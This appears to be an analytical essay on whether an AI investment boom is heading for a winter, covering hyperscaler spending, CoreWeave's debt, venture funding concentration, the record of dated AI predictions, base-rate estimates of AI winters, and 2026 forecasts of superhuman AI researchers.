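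OpenAI is unlikely to be short of cash yet, because it raised about $122 billion in the first quarter. But it doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long the money will last. It has signed a 20-year lease for eight gigawatts of computing in Ohio. Experiments are much easier to cancel than a lease like that, so OpenAI could cut research early if money became tight.

Hyperscalers had not cut back their spending. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reached $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $376.1 billion in all of 2025, according to company filings collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. In October, Mint described the richest of them as so far insensitive to borrowing costs. The spending figures end before the worst of the falls, however, so the next results will be a better test.

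Debt markets had changed the most. In mid-October, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $1.2 million a year, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. The company has since said it won't sell ordinary bonds at current prices and will borrow against customer contracts instead. In late November, its banks began selling a loan secured on its contract with Meta. They expected the loan to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt.

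Lenders were therefore still willing to finance AI, but they wanted borrowers to have a reliable customer. A neocloud that serves Meta can probably keep building, while one that relies on a young AI company will find it harder. Small research companies may be among those that lose access to cheap computing.

CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September. Refinancing it all at 15% instead of 9.675% would add $2.5 billion a year in interest, about 17% of the company's current revenue. CoreWeave doesn't have to refinance everything at once, and loans secured on good contracts should carry lower rates. But the possible extra interest shows why investors worry about rates even while sales are growing fast.

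Some of the evidence from private lenders is weaker than it looks. KSL reports that direct lending, in which funds lend to companies without a bank, fell 28% in the year to the third quarter. That figure covers every industry, and many borrowers had moved to cheaper bank-arranged loans. Direct-lending funds also raised 35% more money in the first nine months of the year than in the same period a year earlier. Banks in Malaysia paused a large loan for Nvidia chips, but they did so days after the United States began requiring export licences for such shipments.

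Venture capital had fallen before the autumn. Private AI funding was $242 billion in the first quarter, about $143.5 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third, according to Crunchbase figures on AIAIAI.FYI's page. That is a drop of 58% in six months, but only about 15% without OpenAI's single round, which made up half of the first quarter's total. The third quarter still brought in nearly half as much as all of 2025. There were no comparable figures yet for the fourth quarter, so the effect of the market falls on private funding was still unknown.

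Companies had also prepared for a downturn. The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026) reports that investors were advising startups to raise as much as they could in case the boom ended. The cash they raised protects research, but it also delays evidence of a winter. A laboratory with two years of cash could keep hiring well into 2028, even after its investors had lost faith.

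Universities and governments are the hardest to assess because the Crunchbase and company figures don't include them. Public bodies usually set budgets once a year, so market falls in October and November could hardly have reduced those budgets by December. A longer slump could still reduce them through lower tax revenue, smaller university endowments and fewer corporate grants. But governments could also spend more to offset a fall in private funding.

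### When money moves within AI

The Huxiu database covers 914 companies across fifteen kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, computer vision and large language models. Investors who left one kind usually moved to another. Funding for a kind of AI could be compared with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of them it had fallen by more than half.

Total private AI investment was much steadier. It fell 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, and then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025, 2.4 times its 2021 level. It has not fallen by more than 22% in any year since 2013. Some themes also recovered. In 2025 dollars, self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

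The yearly totals come from Stanford's AI Index, so they aren't an independent check on it. Crunchbase's figure for 2025 is much lower, at $211 billion, presumably because it counts different deals. But Crunchbase also shows 2025 as a record year, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), so the recovery doesn't depend on one way of counting. The AI Index leaves out most Chinese state funds, which Huxiu says now supply much of China's AI money.

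This record is reassuring, but it covers only one downturn since 2013. Investors who left computer vision after 2020 and office automation after 2021 soon had a more attractive part of AI to invest in, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Companies building frontier models raised only about $1.1 billion that year, and $18 billion the next. A new theme may not appear as quickly next time. None did in the late 1980s, which Huxiu counts as the only time money and people left AI together.

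Concentration makes this harder to repeat. In Huxiu's data, money usually spreads across companies while a theme is popular and concentrates in a few survivors after interest fades. Funding in 2026 has scored the highest in eleven years on an index that combines the speed and size of deals, yet it has also been unusually concentrated. OpenAI alone took about 40% of the world's venture funding in the first quarter, according to Banyan Hill, and four companies took about two-thirds.

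AI also accounts for 82.7% of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021. In 2021, most venture money was in other industries and could later move into AI, but much less is left to move now. The typical gap between companies' funding rounds fell from 13 months to about 8 in 2025. If investors refused to provide more money, many companies would therefore be affected sooner, although those with large reserves could wait.

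Annual funding for office automation fell by about $4.4 billion after 2021, only about 3% of private AI investment at the time. Companies building frontier models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. If that fell by 67%, as computer vision's funding did, the loss would be about $197 billion, more than half of all private AI investment in 2025. Self-driving cars and AI chips, two themes that have already made a comeback, together raised only about $34 billion in the same period.

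## How good are predictions about AI booms?

In 2026, investors put record sums into companies building frontier models, largely because of predictions about what AI will be able to do and when. People who run AI companies have usually promised faster progress than actually occurred, but most independent forecasters have underestimated progress over the last two years.

### Promises with a date

Huxiu's database includes 239 public predictions and promises about AI with a target year. The oldest is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

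| Outcome | Number | Share of the 124 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 13 | 10% |
| Met late | 5 | 4% |
| Met in part | 17 | 14% |
| Not met | 89 | 72% |

Huxiu's headline figure is that about 10% of these 124 predictions came true on time. The article doesn't explain the other 115, many of which have presumably not reached their target year. So far, 5% of all 239 have come true on time.

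Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, mostly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots, and met five of them on time. Everyone else met eight. Their success rate is between 7% and 17%, depending on how many of Musk's 78 are among the 124, so the record would be poor even without him.

Companies have met six of the 95 promises about self-driving. In 2016, for example, Ford said it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving venture. A carmaker can't remove the driver until the car handles almost every situation safely, but a language model can be useful long before it is that reliable, as long as someone checks its work. The self-driving record is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to predictions about software.

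Huxiu concludes that something an AI company promises within three years may well take more than ten. The evidence for this is weak. The five promises that were met late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as planned. The median unmet promise has already taken 3.7 times as long as planned, but short deadlines inflate that ratio. A promise made in 2022 for "next year" has already taken four times as long as planned, while a ten-year promise from 2012 has taken only 1.4 times as long. The database also can't include achievements that nobody promised, so it misses the times when AI arrived early.

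Huxiu also describes optimistic timetables as a way to raise money before the technology is ready. If investors understand this and discount the timetables, a missed deadline won't necessarily end a boom.

A much smaller record, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was among the misses. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code the following year, so some failed forecasts are better described as early than as wrong.

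### Four reasons for overconfidence

Salesmanship can't explain why scientists with nothing to sell have also been too optimistic. Mitchell blames four fallacies:

1. People treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
2. They assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines, and that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. In fact, walking through a crowd is harder for a machine than playing chess, because people don't notice how much work their own brains do.
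3. They name programs and tests after human abilities. Drew McDermott complained about this in 1976, eight years before he warned of an "AI winter". A researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, may mislead a lot of people, himself most of all.
4. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a program could have it without a body.

In mid-2021, Mitchell expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. She included conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out to be harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the next year. The first fallacy she described looks less like a fallacy now that one model can write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

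The second and third have held up better. Models that prove famous theorems still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee. METR's "12-hour time horizon" doesn't measure how long a model can be left to work alone, although the name suggests it does. The fourth is hard to judge from language models, since much of the work people give them doesn't require a body.

Mitchell uses all four to explain optimism, but the second can also make people too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Less than two years later, AI helped to prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers may have judged the task by how hard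 it is for people, when it mattered more that a computer can check a proof.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

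| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

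Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He says one mistake was thinking the faster progress that began in 2024 might fade, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge and would have worked well if progress had slowed. Anyone who always guesses high will score well during rapid progress, so 18 months can't show who would notice a slowdown.

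Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI models would become and how much revenue they would bring in. They were right that the rest of the economy would change slowly and that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### Winters that did not come

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) claimed that AI goes through early success, philosophical criticism and then difficulty or stagnation, returning "almost to the clock" every 30 years. It dated the start of the cycle to 1958, its repeat to 1988 and the start of a third round of criticism to 2018. Two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a cycle, and the first doesn't fit well, because Hubert Dreyfus published its main critique in 1965. The third round of criticism arrived, but stagnation did not follow.

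In 2023, William Eden made a more detailed forecast of a winter. He argued that AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand, that hardware limits would stop them from improving much, and that they wouldn't make enough money. He thought the field looked like a "classic bubble".

An AI governance researcher replied to Eden and estimated a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defining a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. The researcher argued that earlier winters came mainly from a failure to produce impressive results, whereas current systems were already impressive and widely used, and that even if chips improved more slowly, developers could spend more and use better algorithms. The researcher also argued that AI looks less reliable than it is because people pay most attention to its newest abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to sort any of 50 lists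 of ten numbers, but a later version behind ChatGPT sorted all five lists it was given.

So far the reply's predictions have been more accurate. Private investment in AI more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. But the reply also predicted that products like ChatGPT would be profitable within a year or two, and Anthropic was still moving between operating profit and loss in 2026. If there is no winter by 2030, that will be strong evidence against a forecast of 75%, but it will barely help show whether 5% was a better forecast than 15%.

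The disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 prompted more such claims. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian edition of an MIT Technology Review article by Lovely, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a wider story in the media and universities that progress had more or less stopped, but points out that GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

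80,000 Hours also gives a better argument for a slowdown. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and the world didn't have enough chips for another increase of that size. The organisation wasn't confident in it, because whenever one method had reached diminishing returns, developers had found another to scale up. Progress then sped up in 2026.

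Forecasts that AI progress will stall often identify a real limit on one method and treat it as a limit on the whole field. Developers have had to find another method only three or four times, which is weak support for the usual reply that they always find one.

### Two base rates, 13% and 75%

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. For AI winters, the base rate depends heavily on which cases count as similar.

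One approach is to count years. Researchers launched the field in 1956, and histories usually list two winters in the 70 years since, or 0.143 for every five years. If winters start at random at a steady rate, the chance that at least one starts in any five years is

1 − e^(−0.143) ≈ 13%

Another approach is to count booms. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it happened before:

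chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of earlier booms and s is the number that ended in a winter. There were two earlier booms and both ended in a winter, so the formula gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%.

Small changes in the history move both answers:

| What is counted | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years, with two winters | 2 in 70 | 13% in any five years |
| Years, with only the 1980s winter | 1 in 70 | 7% in any five years |
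| Booms, with two winters | 2 of 2 | 75% for this boom |
| Booms, with only the 1980s winter | 1 of 2 | 50% for this boom |
| Booms, adding the one that peaked in 2021 | 2 of 3 | 60% for this boom |
| Yearly changes in private AI investment | 0 halvings in 12 | 28% chance of a halving within five years |

The second and fourth rows follow Haigh and Huxiu, who count only one real winter. In the fifth row, the fall in private investment after 2021 counts as the end of a boom without a winter. The last row applies Laplace's rule year by year. The chance of a winter is 1 in 14 in the first year and falls slightly after each year without one, so the chance over five years is 5 in 18.

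The 13% figure is probably too low for a boom, because it includes quiet years when there was little funding to lose. If only 25 of the 70 years were boom years (a guess), the same method gives 33% for five years of boom. The 75% figure has no time limit, so a winter in 2045 would count. It is also based on just two real booms, to which Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary ones, one that ended in winter and one that didn't. Historians are also more likely to remember a boom that ended badly.

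Evidence about the present boom should change either estimate, but people who start with very different estimates will still disagree widely. Suppose today's evidence is three times as likely if no winter is coming as it would be if one were coming. Someone who started with a 13% chance of a winter should then lower it to about 5%, and someone who started with 75% should lower it to 50%.

### What forecasters expect now

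The boldest current forecast is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

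Their biggest single reason is METR's report on the research speed-up at Anthropic, and they support the date with several calculations:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
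| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. If the speed-up is smaller than that data suggests, several of the dates will be wrong together. The group's own model did badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is.

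The group has moved its forecasts in both directions. During 2025 it pushed its dates one to two years later, according to 80,000 Hours, after accounting for improvements becoming harder to find. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Some newspapers made the earlier delay look larger than it was. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, these newspapers compared the group's old most likely date with its new median, the date by which it sees a 50% chance of the event having happened. The median can be years later than the most likely date.

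Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the shift among experts, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community, whose most influential new evidence is a heavily redacted report from METR. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

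The people who disagree most strongly study different data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. Anthropic hasn't published comparable details, so he uses little or no data from it, and the two sides are partly describing different companies.

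The deadline for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is near. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define the prediction precisely enough to check, and estimates around a 6% chance that it comes true on time.

Broader groups expected slower progress, but their forecasts are older. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a survey on what might block AGI by 2040, but the survey closed on 11 May, months before METR's report.

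Predicted dates for AGI also can't show whether researchers think present methods are good enough. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing.

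If the forecasts for 2027 turn out wrong, investors may be disappointed, but that doesn't have to cause an AI winter. During 2025, Metaculus users moved their predicted date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033, and private investment in AI still reached a record.

The play-money site Manifold has a prediction market called *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, which runs until 2031. It resolves as "yes" if AI capabilities appear to stop improving for at least 12 months and people have taken significant action intended to pause AI development. Government policy, agreements among developers and the destruction of computers would all count as such action. In September 2025 the market's probability was 24%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2023, because the market would resolve as "no" if funding collapsed without anyone intending it, and as "yes" after a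 successful pause even if investment kept rising.
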